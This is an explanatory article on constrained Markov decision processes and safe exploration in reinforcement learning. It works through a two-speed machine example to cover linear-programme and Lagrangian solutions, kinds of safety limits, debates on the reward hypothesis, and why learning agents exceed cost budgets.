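# Constrained Markov decision processes and safe exploration: keeping safety limits while learning an unknown environment

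## What is a constrained Markov decision process, and how is one solved?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an uncertain environment, collects reward, and must keep a second total, called the cost, within a fixed limit. For a warehouse robot, the reward might count deliveries and the cost might count collisions. Operations researchers developed the model for problems such as controlling queues, where an operator wants high throughput without long delays. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) became the standard reference. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, later adopted the model to state safety requirements. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026)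 describes it as the prevalent formalism for safe reinforcement learning.

If the agent knows how its environment behaves, finding the best behaviour within the budget is a computational problem, with standard methods for problems of moderate size. Safe exploration is harder because the agent lacks this knowledge and must try actions to learn what they do, which can itself break the budget. Most methods for safe exploration repeatedly solve the known-environment problem using estimates in place of the true quantities, so the solution for a known environment comes first.

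### The model

An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), which give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Each step gives a reward r(s, a). A reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A policy π is a rule that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state.

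A CMDP adds a cost c(s, a) and a budget d. Every policy then has two totals, an expected discounted reward and an expected discounted cost:

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  and  C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ].

The problem is to

maximise V(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d.

A policy that meets the constraint is called feasible. A CMDP may have several costs, each with its own budget, but this changes little in what follows. Total reward and total cost are both averages over random outcomes, so a feasible policy can still exceed the budget on a particular run.

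A machine with one state and two speeds will serve as the example throughout. At each step, running fast gives a reward of 1 and a wear cost of 1, while running slow gives a reward of 0.2 and no cost. The discount factor is 0.9 and the budget is 3. If the machine runs fast with probability p at each step, then V = 2 + 8p and C = 10p. Always running fast gives a value of 10, but its cost of 10 is more than three times the budget, while always running slow has no cost and a value of only 2. The largest p that the budget allows is 0.3, which gives a value of 4.4.

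The answer is easy to see with one state but not with many, because the action probabilities in one state change how often the agent reaches all the others, which makes V and C complicated functions of π.

### The linear programme

The standard way out is to describe a policy by where it spends its time. The occupancy measure of a policy assigns to each state-action pair the expected discounted share of time that the agent spends on it:

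x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The expected reward is a weighted sum, V(π) = Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ), and the expected cost has the same form with c in place of r, so both are linear in x.

Not every table of shares belongs to a policy, since an agent can be in a state only if it started there or arrived from somewhere. To turn this into an equation, take the share of time in state s and split off the first step. That step contributes (1 − γ) μ(s), where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s. Every later visit to s follows some pair (s′, a′) one step earlier and so carries one more factor of γ. Adding up all the ways of arriving gives one flow constraint per state, and the whole problem becomes a linear programme, that is, the maximisation of a linear function under linear constraints:

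- Objective: maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ).
- Flow, for every state s: Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′), where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′).
- Cost: Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) / (1 − γ) ≤ d.
- Sign: x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every pair.

In state s, the policy obtained from the solution x takes action a with probability x(s, a) / Σ_b x(s, b), where the sum runs over all actions b. If that sum is zero, any choice of action will do. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) proves that this policy has the occupancy measure x. For this fixed policy, the flow constraints become a system of linear equations with exactly one solution, because γ is below 1. Both x and the policy's occupancy measure solve that system, so they are equal. The same argument shows that memory brings no advantage. A policy that depends on the whole history also has an occupancy measure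 that satisfies the flow constraints, so some policy that depends only on the current state has the same value and cost.

Borkar's *Convex Analytic Methods in Markov Decision Processes* describes the general method as recasting an optimisation problem over time as a static one over a convex set of measures. For the machine, the flow constraint is x(fast) + x(slow) = 0.1 + 0.9 (x(fast) + x(slow)), which means that the two shares add up to 1. The objective is 10 x(fast) + 2 x(slow), and the cost constraint is 10 x(fast) ≤ 3. The solution is x(fast) = 0.3 and x(slow) = 0.7.

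Papers scale the occupancy measure differently, and the difference can change the answer. *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) leaves out the factor 1 − γ, so its measure counts discounted visits (10 in total for the machine) and the programme needs no division. Kushwaha and colleagues use shares but do not divide the value or the cost by 1 − γ. Taken literally, their cost constraint for the machine is x(fast) ≤ 3. Every policy satisfies that, so the programme would return the always-fast policy, whose true cost is 10.

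Much of the theory of learning replaces discounting with episodes of a fixed length H, after which the agent starts again. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) gives the linear programme for this case. It has a separate set of shares for each step, so it needs H variables for each state-action pair instead of one. The flow constraints tie the shares at step h to those at step h − 1.

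### Why the best policy may have to randomise

An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning it fixes one action for each state, but a CMDP may not. In the machine example, the only feasible deterministic policy is to always choose slow, which has a value of 2, compared with 4.4 for the optimal randomised policy.

The reason is geometric. The tables of shares that satisfy the flow constraints form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and as Denardo and colleagues note, its corners are the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. A linear objective over a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, so a problem without a budget has a deterministic optimum. The cost constraint cuts through the polytope and makes new corners where the cut crosses an edge. A new corner inside an edge is a mixture of the two deterministic policies at the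 edge's ends. For the machine, the polytope is the line segment from always slow to always fast, and the budget cuts it 30% of the way along.

An optimal policy can need very little randomness. Feinberg and Shwartz proved in *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) that with M constraints, some optimal policy uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one. In a problem with a thousand states and a single budget, that policy therefore randomises in at most one state. Denardo and colleagues add that a mixture of at most M + 1 deterministic policies is enough, and that these can be ordered so that consecutive policies differ in a single state.

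The machine can carry out such a mixture by tossing a weighted coin at every step, or by tossing it once at the start and then running fast for ever with probability 0.3 and slow for ever otherwise. Feinberg and Shwartz describe another type of optimal policy, which randomises only early on and then follows a fixed rule. For the machine, one such policy runs slow for eleven steps, runs fast on the twelfth with probability of about 0.56, and runs fast at every step after that. All three policies have an expected cost of 3 and a value of 4.4, but their outcomes are very different. Under the single coin toss, three runs in ten cost 10, while under the last policy the machine always ends up running fast for ever. All three meet the same budget because it constrains only the expected discounted total.

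The best policy also depends on where the agent starts, unlike in an ordinary Markov decision process. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only the first step counts (γ = 0). Starting on the right earns 1 on the main reward and 1 on a second reward, whose average must not fall below zero. An agent that starts on the left can stay, which earns 0 on both, or move right, which earns 1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. If the agent starts on the left with probability 0.75, the best policy is to stay with probability 2/3. If it always starts on the left, it must always stay. If it starts on the left at most half the time, it can always move, because the second reward earned from starts on the right offsets the −1 from each move.

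Sharing a budget across states makes an optimal policy harder to compute. Dynamic programming, the usual method for ordinary Markov decision processes, works backwards from the end and relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from any point on, whatever has happened so far. With a shared budget, the right action in one state depends on how much of the budget the policy uses in others. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that constraints on expected state-action frequencies can produce a unique optimal policy that violates the principle. Constraints on each sample path (each actual run) do not cause this problem.

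Some users prefer deterministic policies for accountability and reproducibility. However, deciding whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves this by turning a graph into a decision process whose states are the N vertices and whose actions are the outgoing edges. Leaving one chosen vertex gives a reward of 1. A deterministic policy starting from that vertex has a total discounted reward of exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ) only if it visits every other vertex once before it returns. Two constraints can force the total to equal that value, so a feasibility test would also detect Hamiltonian cycles, which is itself an NP-hard problem. For randomised policies, solving the linear programme settles feasibility in polynomial time.

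### The multiplier as the price of cost

The second classical method puts a price on cost and removes the constraint. For a multiplier λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = V(π) − λ (C(π) − d).

For any given λ, maximising L over policies means solving an ordinary Markov decision process with reward r − λc, so dynamic programming applies again. The maximum, g(λ), is never below the true optimum, because a feasible policy has C(π) ≤ d, which makes the second term of L nonnegative. Minimising g over λ gives the tightest such bound. In a finite CMDP with a feasible policy, this bound equals the true optimum (strong duality), and the minimising λ is the optimal multiplier.

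The Lagrangian of the machine's three main policies, at three prices, shows how this works:

| Policy | Value | Cost | L at λ = 0.7 | L at λ = 0.8 | L at λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 2 | 0 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Fast 30% of the time | 4.4 | 3 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Always fast | 10 | 10 | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.7 |

The largest entry in each column is g(λ), and it is smallest at λ = 0.8, where it equals the true optimum of 4.4. This λ is also the amount of reward gained per unit of extra budget. Raising the budget from 3 to 4 lets the machine run fast 40% of the time and increases the value by 0.8, to 5.2. Once the budget reaches 10, the constraint no longer binds and the optimal λ falls to zero.

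The right multiplier gives the optimal value of a CMDP but not the optimal policy, so solving an ordinary MDP with that penalty is not enough. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains why, and the middle column of the table shows an example. At λ = 0.8, the fast action's reward after the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, the same as the slow action's. Every policy therefore ties, including the one with a cost of 10. If λ is slightly lower, the best policy for the penalised problem is always fast, and if it is slightly higher, always slow. No value of λ makes the 30% mixture the only optimal policy.

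Algorithms get around this by adjusting the price and averaging. A typical rule is

λ ← max(0, λ + η (C(π) − d)),

with a small step size η. The price rises while the current policy overspends and falls while it underspends. Near the optimum the machine's policy flips between always fast and always slow, and it is the average over many rounds that approaches the 30% mixture. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, build their policy in this way, as a mixture of the policies from many such updates. Liu, Halev and Liu (2021), in *Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, call Lagrangian relaxation the most common approach to budgets on cumulative cost. If an agent runs each intermediate policy in the real world instead of averaging on paper, it pays the real cost of the always-fast rounds.

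### What slack contributes

Slater's condition requires that some policy have an expected cost strictly below the budget. A policy's slack is the budget minus its expected cost, and the largest slack of any policy, ζ = d − min C(π), is the Slater constant. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) treats ζ as a measure of the feasible region's size and the problem's difficulty. For the machine, ζ is 3 because the always-slow policy has an expected cost of 0.

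A known, finite CMDP does not need slack for strong duality, which follows from the linear programme alone. Slack does two other things. It keeps the multiplier from growing without limit. Take a policy with value V₀ and slack ζ, and write V for the optimal value and λ for the optimal multiplier. By strong duality no policy's Lagrangian exceeds V at that λ, so V₀ + λζ ≤ V, and therefore

λ ≤ (V − V₀) / ζ.

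The machine example meets this bound exactly, since (4.4 − 2)/3 = 0.8. With the same gap in value and a slack of only 0.1, the bound would be 24. Efroni and colleagues call this ratio ρ and use it to analyze algorithms that adjust the Lagrange multiplier.

Slack also gives an agent with imperfect estimates room for error, because the agent can aim for a cost of d − Δ, a margin Δ below the budget. If Δ is no larger than the slack ζ, some policy still meets this tighter limit. One such policy mixes the optimal policy with the slack policy, giving the slack policy a weight of Δ/ζ. The mixture has a cost of at most d − Δ and gives up at most Δ (V − V₀)/ζ of reward. For the machine, a margin of 0.5 lowers the value by 0.4. If the slack were 0.1, no policy could meet a margin of 0.5.

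Slater's condition requires only that a policy with slack exists. It is a much stronger assumption that the agent knows such a policy, called a baseline policy, before it starts.

### Tools for learning in an unknown environment

An agent that does not know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs can estimate them from experience. If it has taken action a in state s n times, it estimates P(s′ | s, a) as the fraction of those times that it landed in s′, and the cost as the average cost it observed. It then puts an interval around each estimate, wide enough to contain the true value with high probability. In Efroni and colleagues' OptCMDP algorithm, the half-width of the interval for a cost shrinks like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many trials. For a transition probability p, the half-width shrinks roughly like √(p(1 − p)/n) plus a term in 1/n. The uncertainty set is the set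 of all models whose parameters lie within these intervals. Prior knowledge can shrink the set further.

The agent then has to plan with a set of models rather than one. An optimistic agent plans with the most favourable model in the set, and a pessimistic agent plans with the least favourable. Suppose the machine's operator knows the rewards and that running slow has zero cost, but knows only that the cost of running fast is between 0.8 and 1.2. An optimistic operator assumes 0.8 and runs fast 37.5% of the time, which gives a true cost of 3.75 and exceeds the budget. A pessimistic operator assumes 1.2 and runs fast 25% of the time, which gives a true cost of 2.5. This is within the budget, but the value is 4.0 instead of 4.4.

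Reinforcement learning without constraints usually relies on optimism. If the true model is in the uncertainty set, the agent never rules out the best policy, and its planned value is at least the true optimum. When a policy earns less than planned, the agent has usually visited parts of the environment it knew little about, and the new data shrink the set. Efroni and colleagues extend this approach to CMDPs by being optimistic about the cost as well. The planning problem then always has a feasible solution, as long as the true model lies in the set. However, the executed policy may exceed the cost limit, as the optimistic agent does in the machine example.

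Pessimism about cost keeps the policy within budget in every model in the set, but early on it may rule out every policy. If the operator also knew only that running slow costs between 0 and 0.5, the worst case for always running slow would be a total of 5, and no policy would be certain to stay within budget. Optimism and pessimism can also be combined. When Liu, Li and Yang want a final policy with no violation, they use optimistic estimates of reward and cost and compensate by setting the budget a margin Δ below the true one.

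Two measures, each summed over all episodes, track how well the learning goes. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best feasible policy, and violation is the amount by which the expected cost of the executed policies exceeds the budget. They have to be read together because a learner can gain reward by exceeding the budget. In the machine example, the optimistic learner gets a reward of 5.0, more than the best feasible policy, so its regret is negative.

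Violations can also be added up with or without letting episodes below the limit offset those above it. Suppose each episode is a fresh run of the machine, and the agent alternates between running it fast 60% of the time, at a cost of 6, and always running it slow. Over 100 episodes, half exceed the limit by 3 and half fall below it by 3, so the signed total is zero. If only the excesses count, the total is 150. Efroni and colleagues bound the sum of excesses for their algorithms based on the linear programme. For those based on the Lagrangian, they could bound only the signed sum, and they leave open whether a stronger guarantee is possible. Their bounds grow like √K over K episodes, so the average violation per episode tends to zero, though the total may keep growing.

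The other common guarantee, called PAC (probably approximately correct), concerns the policy the agent returns at the end. After a bounded number of samples, that policy's value is, with high probability, within ε of the best. Liu and colleagues distinguish two versions for CMDPs: relaxed feasibility, which lets the returned policy exceed the budget by up to ε, and strict feasibility, which allows no excess. For the relaxed version, with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, they prove that on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes are enough, up to logarithmic factors, which matches the known lower bound for unconstrained problems. Their bound for the strict version also grows as the slack shrinks.

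Some PAC results assume a generative model, a simulator that the agent can query for the outcome of any action in any state without first reaching that state. Liu and colleagues do not assume one, so their agent collects its data by acting in the environment. But "zero violation" in the strict version applies only to the policy returned at the end, and the definition does not limit the cost of the episodes the agent runs to find that policy.

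## Which safety limits can a cost budget express, and which can it not?

A CMDP limits the average total cost. This suits harms that accumulate, such as wear on a bearing, energy drawn from a battery, exposure to radiation, or minor collisions across a fleet of warehouse robots, because one unit of harm is much like another and the operator cares about the sum. The survey by Liu and colleagues adds shared resources, such as a family phone plan whose members may exceed their own portion a limited number of times. The limit fits less well when the harm comes late, or when one large accident matters more than many small ones.

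### How much late harm counts

The discount factor γ determines how much later harm counts toward the total. A harm 50 steps ahead counts at about 0.5% of its size with γ = 0.9, and at about 60% with γ = 0.99. With a low γ, a harmful policy can therefore have a small discounted total. One of the machine's optimal policies runs slow for eleven steps and fast from the thirteenth on. It meets the budget of 3, but after 100 steps it has caused about 89 units of wear, compared with 30 for a machine that runs fast 30% of the time.

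Discounting is appropriate if the operation may really stop at any moment, because γ = 0.9 gives the same expected totals as a 10% chance that the run ends after each step. If late wear matters as much as early wear, a limit on the average cost per step is a better fit:

E[ (1/T) Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d, where T is the number of steps.

With T = 100 and a limit of 0.3, the delayed policy fails, since its average is 0.89.

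A designer can also give reward and harm separate discount factors. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* proves that if any policy is feasible, there is still an optimal policy that randomises only early on. The computation becomes harder, though. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites Eugene Feinberg's result that testing feasibility is NP-hard with m states and 2m − 1 constraints that all have different discount factors.

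Discounting also affects limits on the probability of failure. The usual method assigns a cost of 1 when the agent enters a failure state and 0 otherwise. Kushwaha and colleagues describe the resulting expected total as "essentially" the discounted probability of failure. With γ = 0.9, a policy that is certain to fail after 50 steps has an expected total of 0.005, so it satisfies a 1% limit. Without discounting, the expected total equals the probability of failure if episodes have a fixed length and the cost is counted only once per episode.

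### Five kinds of limit

Let Z be the total undiscounted cost of a run, where no cost is negative. Two policies show how the main types of limit differ. The steady policy gives Z = 1 in every run. The risky policy gives Z = 0 in 99% of runs and Z = 100 in the remaining 1%.

| Limit | Condition | Steady policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | E[Z] ≤ 1 | Passes (1) | Passes (1) |
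| Every step | c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ 1 at every step, with probability 1 | Passes | Fails if the 100 falls in one step |
| Each run, with a stated probability | P(Z > 1) ≤ 5% | Passes (0%) | Passes (1%) |
| Each run, almost surely | P(Z > 1) = 0 | Passes | Fails |
| Conditional value at risk | Average of Z over the worst 5% of runs ≤ 1 | Passes (1) | Fails (20) |

A budget on expected cost gives only weak protection against disasters. If costs are never negative and average at most 1, Markov's inequality guarantees that the probability of a cost of 100 or more is at most 1%, and the risky policy has exactly that probability.

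A limit at every step rules out single large harms. Kushwaha and colleagues list motor torque in robots, voltage in power grids and pressure in chemical plants, where exceeding the limit once can do lasting damage. But a per-step limit doesn't cap the total cost. For example, a limit of 1 per step allows a policy that costs 1 at each of 100 steps, for a total of 100 in every run.

A limit that each run must meet with a stated probability ignores how far a run exceeds it. If 5% of runs may exceed the limit, the risky policy would still pass if its rare cost rose from 100 to 10,000, while a policy that costs 1.01 in every run would fail.

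Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the size into account. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, call it average value at risk and define it in two steps. The value at risk VaR_τ(Z) is the smallest number x for which P(Z ≤ x) ≥ τ. The CVaR at level α is the average of these values above α:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/(1 − α)) ∫ VaR_τ(Z) dτ, with τ running from α to 1.

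For the risky policy at α = 0.95, VaR_τ is 0 up to τ = 0.99 and 100 beyond it, so the CVaR is 0.01 × 100/0.05 = 20. If the rare cost were 10,000 instead, the CVaR would be 2,000. CVaR is never below the value at risk at the same level, so a policy that keeps its CVaR within a limit also keeps at least 95% of its runs within that limit.

The stricter limits are usually harder to compute with. An expected budget is one linear constraint in the linear programme. Kushwaha and colleagues note that CVaR generally breaks this linear structure, and Liu and colleagues report in their survey that optimising under a probability limit is NP-hard.

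A budget on expected cost can express an outright ban exactly if each visit to a forbidden state costs 1 and the budget is zero. Since costs cannot be negative, an expected cost of zero means that the agent visits a forbidden state with probability zero. This works for any discount factor above zero. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* suggests setting the discount factor to zero as well, but then only the first step counts, and the constraint only stops the agent from starting in a forbidden state. Because no policy can have an expected cost below zero, a ban leaves no slack, and learning algorithms that depend on slack lose their guarantees.

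### Adding the remaining budget to the state

An agent can keep each run within a limit by tracking how much of the budget is left. Let b be the remaining budget, which starts at d and becomes (b − c)/γ after a step with cost c. The division by γ is needed because the original total discounts costs by a factor of γ at each step. If costs are never negative, the run stays within d exactly when the cost of each step is no more than the b available at that step.

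The machine again has a budget of 3 and a discount factor of 0.9. It can run fast three times, which leaves b = 0.40. It then runs slow for nine steps, and b grows by a factor of 1/0.9 at each step until it reaches 1.03, enough for one more fast step. If the machine stays slow after that, every run has a cost of 2.99 and a value of 4.39, almost the 4.4 that the best policy earns under the expected budget. This policy involves no coin toss, but it depends on b. Memory is therefore an advantage under a limit on each run, though not under an expected budget.

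The machine gives up so little because nothing in its environment is random. In a random environment, the agent must keep some of its budget in reserve for bad luck, and it must avoid states from which even the most careful actions could incur a cost above b.

The same device handles limits that must hold with a stated probability. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes a method by Xu and Mannor (2011) that builds a larger CMDP in which the expected cost equals the probability that the original total meets its target. As a simple illustration, suppose each run that goes over budget ends with a cost of 1 and every other run ends with a cost of 0. The average cost is then the probability of going over. The method works for small problems but scales badly, because it needs a copy of every state for each level of remaining budget.

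Adding other kinds of memory to the state lets a cost budget express more rules. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example "always avoid region X unless Y happens". If the state records whether Y has happened, this rule becomes a ban on states where the agent is in X and Y has not happened.

### Could a fixed penalty replace the constraint?

A simpler approach drops the constraint and reduces the reward by a fixed penalty λ for each unit of cost. This fails for the machine because the best policy jumps from always fast to always slow as λ passes 0.8.

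The effect of a penalty also depends on the scale of the rewards. Suppose a designer sets λ = 0.9 so that the machine always runs slow. If the reward for running fast later rises from 1 to 1.5, the fast action is worth 0.6 after the penalty and the slow one 0.2, so the machine always runs fast and incurs a cost of 10. Under a budget of 3, the best policy would still run fast 30% of the time. More generally, Kushwaha and colleagues point out that a weighted sum of reward and cost needs tuning and does not guarantee that the policy meets the constraint.

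A fixed penalty does work for a ban, which is a budget of zero. If the machine's budget were zero, any λ above 0.8 would give the correct policy of always choosing slow. In any finite CMDP with a budget of zero and a feasible policy, every penalty above the optimal multiplier leads to an optimal policy that respects the ban. But that multiplier depends on the rewards and transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not yet know.

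With a positive budget, the penalty multiplier has to keep changing. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Csaba Szepesvári argues that how fast it changes matters. He simulated a problem with one state and two actions whose best policy takes each action half the time. When the multiplier changed faster than the policy, the policy settled at one half. When the multiplier changed more slowly, as in almost all the learning papers he reviews, the policy kept swinging between the two extremes. He says he has not seen a complete analysis of the version he recommends.

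### The reward hypothesis

These difficulties bear on the reward hypothesis, proposed by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton, which holds that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Szepesvári concludes that the hypothesis is too narrow for problems with limits on expected totals, because no ordinary Markov decision process with the same states and actions is equivalent to such a problem. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) reach a similar result for a larger class of problems, in which the goal is a convex function of the shares of time that a policy spends on each state-action pair. They show that a stationary reward, which depends only on the state and action and not on time, cannot express these goals. Their result does not cover rewards that change during learning, as they do when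 an algorithm adjusts the multiplier.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, approach the question from the other side and ask which goals the hypothesis covers. They describe a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. They prove that a reward based only on the latest observation and action can represent the preference exactly when it satisfies five axioms:

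- Completeness: any two distributions can be compared.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a discount factor, which may depend on that step.

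Constrained goals can violate independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, a fast run earns a reward of 1 and a safety score of −1, while a careful run earns a reward of 0 and a safety score of +1. The average safety score must not be negative. Option A is an even chance of either run, with an average reward of 0.5 and an average score of 0. Option B is the fast run for certain, which the constraint forbids because its score is −1, so A is better. If each option is mixed half and half with the careful run, A has a reward of 0.25 and a score of 0.5, and B has a reward of 0.5 and a score of 0. Both are then allowed, and B is better because its reward is higher.

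Their example for continuity mistakenly treats the careful run as infeasible, although its safety score is positive. The argument holds if the fast run replaces it. Option A exactly meets the safety limit, so mixing in any amount of the fast run makes it infeasible and therefore worse than every feasible option. Unmixed, A is better than a feasible option with less reward, so no mixture of A and the fast run is exactly as good as that option.

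Bowling and colleagues and Szepesvári agree that a fixed reward cannot always replace a constraint. Szepesvári counts this against the reward hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues conclude that some constrained goals are not goals by their definition, because the preferences behind them violate the rationality axioms. Their conclusion is persuasive when the budget describes what one person wants for one run. It is less persuasive when the budget is a cap that somebody else has set on an average. For example, if a regulator limits a company's mean emissions per vehicle, adding clean vehicles to the fleet allows the company to include a dirtier one.

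### Haviv's objection

The same kind of reversal can appear in the middle of a run. Haviv gave an example in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, and Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reproduce it with its numbers. The agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average over all runs. From the start, chance sends it with probability 1/2 to a region that it can never leave, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state y and makes its only choice:

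- Action a leads to a region that pays $10 per step and has few bad states.
- Action b leads to a region that pays $20 per step, where the agent spends 10% of its time in bad states.

Action b is not allowed when the average is calculated from the start, because it would be 0.5 × (20% + 10%) = 15%, so the optimal policy must take a. But an agent that began at y would take b, since 10% is within the limit and the pay is double. An agent that reaches y from the start therefore gives up $10 per step because of harm in a region it already knows it will never enter.

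Chong and colleagues reply that the problem at y differs from the problem at the start. The unlucky half of the runs contributes 10 percentage points to the average, which leaves 2.5 points for the other half, or a limit of 5% within those runs. They prove that the original policy is optimal at y under this residual limit. Unlike the remaining budget b of the previous sections, which falls only when the agent itself incurs cost, the limit at y falls from 12.5% to 5% before the agent has visited a bad state.

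Chong and colleagues doubt that their answer would satisfy Haviv. They point out that the adjustment can also make the limit far too loose in states that the agent rarely reaches. Suppose that 99% of runs spend 12% of their time in bad states and the other 1% reach y. The average stays within 12.5% even if the agent spends 62% of its time after y in bad states.

Whether the residual limit is reasonable depends on what the budget is for. An operator who must keep the average across 1,000 machines under a cap needs the lucky machines to offset the unlucky ones, so action a is correct. For a single vehicle with one passenger, harm that would have happened in another branch is no reason to drive differently in this one.

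Haviv's remedy is to constrain each sample path instead of the average. *Multichain Markov decision processes with a sample path constraint* (1991) studies a limit of this type, in which the long-run average cost must stay within a given value with probability one. In Haviv's example, however, a sample-path limit of 12.5% would leave no feasible policy, since half the runs end up at 20% whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues conclude that constraints should cover only what the agent can control. Here, that would mean leaving the unlucky region out of the constraint, which would allow action b.

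Risk measures do not automatically avoid the problem. Chow and Pavone give an example with a limit on the variance of the total cost. The first step costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the second normally costs 10, so the total is 10 or 20 and its variance is 25. If the limit is below 25, the optimal policy deliberately raises the second step's cost to 20 whenever the first step cost 0. The total is then always 20, with zero variance, but the agent has incurred 10 in unnecessary cost. They also describe a case in which CVaR is too high at the outset but acceptable in every state that can follow. They solve this by building the risk measure from one-step measures and adding the remaining risk allowance to the state. The agent then chooses both an action and an allowance for each possible next state.

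### What the cost signal has to measure

All of these limits apply to the cost the agent receives, which may differ from the actual harm. If the machine's sensor records only half of the true wear, running fast 60% of the time produces a measured cost of 3 and a true cost of 6. A stricter type of limit does not correct this, because it uses the same readings. Similarly, a cost of 1 per collision counts a scraped shelf and an injured worker equally. In CMDP theory, the cost signal is given, and Kushwaha and colleagues treat choosing the right objective as a separate problem that complements safe reinforcement learning.

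Some requirements concern what the agent could still do, as well as what it does. For example, a robot may be required to always be able to get back to its charging station. A designer can express this requirement by assigning a cost to every state from which the robot cannot return, but identifying those states requires knowing the transition probabilities, which the robot is still trying to learn.

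## Why does ordinary exploration break the budget?

A learning agent can exceed its budget for three reasons. Its estimates contain errors, an optimistic planner favours the actions whose cost it underestimates most, and a method that penalises cost raises the penalty only after the agent has exceeded the budget. The two-speed machine can show each effect separately. Its budget is still 3, and each episode is a new run.

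### Errors in the estimated costs and transitions

Suppose each fast step causes 0 or 2 units of wear with equal probability, so the average is still 1. The operator does not know this average and treats the mean of past readings, ĉ, as exact. The best policy in the estimated model runs fast with probability 0.3/ĉ. Its true cost is 3/ĉ, which exceeds the budget whenever ĉ is below 1. After 100 readings, the standard error of ĉ is 0.1, and an estimate one standard error too low, 0.9, gives a true cost of 3.33. After 10,000 readings, the standard error is 0.01, and an estimate of 0.99 gives 3.03.

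More data makes the excess smaller but hardly changes how often it occurs. The estimate ĉ is too low in nearly half of all cases, whether it is based on 100 readings or 10,000. Because the optimal policy lies exactly on the budget of 3, any underestimate puts the true cost over the limit. If the operator aimed for a cost of 2.5 instead, the true cost would exceed 3 only if ĉ fell below 0.83, which has about a 4% chance of happening after 100 readings and practically none after 10,000.

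Choosing among many policies makes matters worse, because a policy with an underestimated cost is more likely to look feasible. Suppose twenty routes through a warehouse each have a true cost of 3.2, and the agent has an independent estimate of each with a standard error of 0.2. Each route has a 16% chance of appearing to be within the budget of 3, but the chance that at least one does is 97%. If these routes earn more reward than the feasible ones, the planner will almost always pick a route that is over budget.

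Errors in the estimated transition probabilities add up over the steps of an episode. Suppose a robot has a 0.3% chance of slipping at each step, so it slips 0.3 times on average in a 100-step episode. There is a 20% chance that it slips at most once in 1,000 steps of practice. It would then estimate the chance of slipping at 0.1% or less per step and predict at most 0.1 slips per episode.

The agent starts with no data. Without a model, it has to learn safety by trial and error and may violate safety limits in its first interactions (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020, *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*).

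### Optimism and the extended linear programme

Optimism turns estimation error into a systematic bias toward the settings tried least, because their lowest plausible costs are furthest below their measured averages. Suppose the machine has two fast settings, A and B, each with a reward of 1 and a true cost of 1. The operator has tried A 100 times and B only 4 times, and both average costs are exactly 1. If the half-width of the interval is 1/√n after n trials, the lowest plausible cost is 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B. The optimistic planner therefore prefers B and runs it 60% of the time, at a true cost of 6. With A, it would have run fast 33% of the time, at a true cost of 3.33.

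The OptCMDP algorithm of Efroni and colleagues applies this principle to a whole CMDP. In each episode it takes four steps:

1. It updates its estimates and their intervals, which it keeps separately for each step of the episode.
2. It sets every cost to the lower end of its interval and every reward to the upper end.
3. It searches for the policy and the transition model that together give the highest reward within the budget. The model must lie within the intervals.
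4. It runs that policy for one episode and adds the new data.

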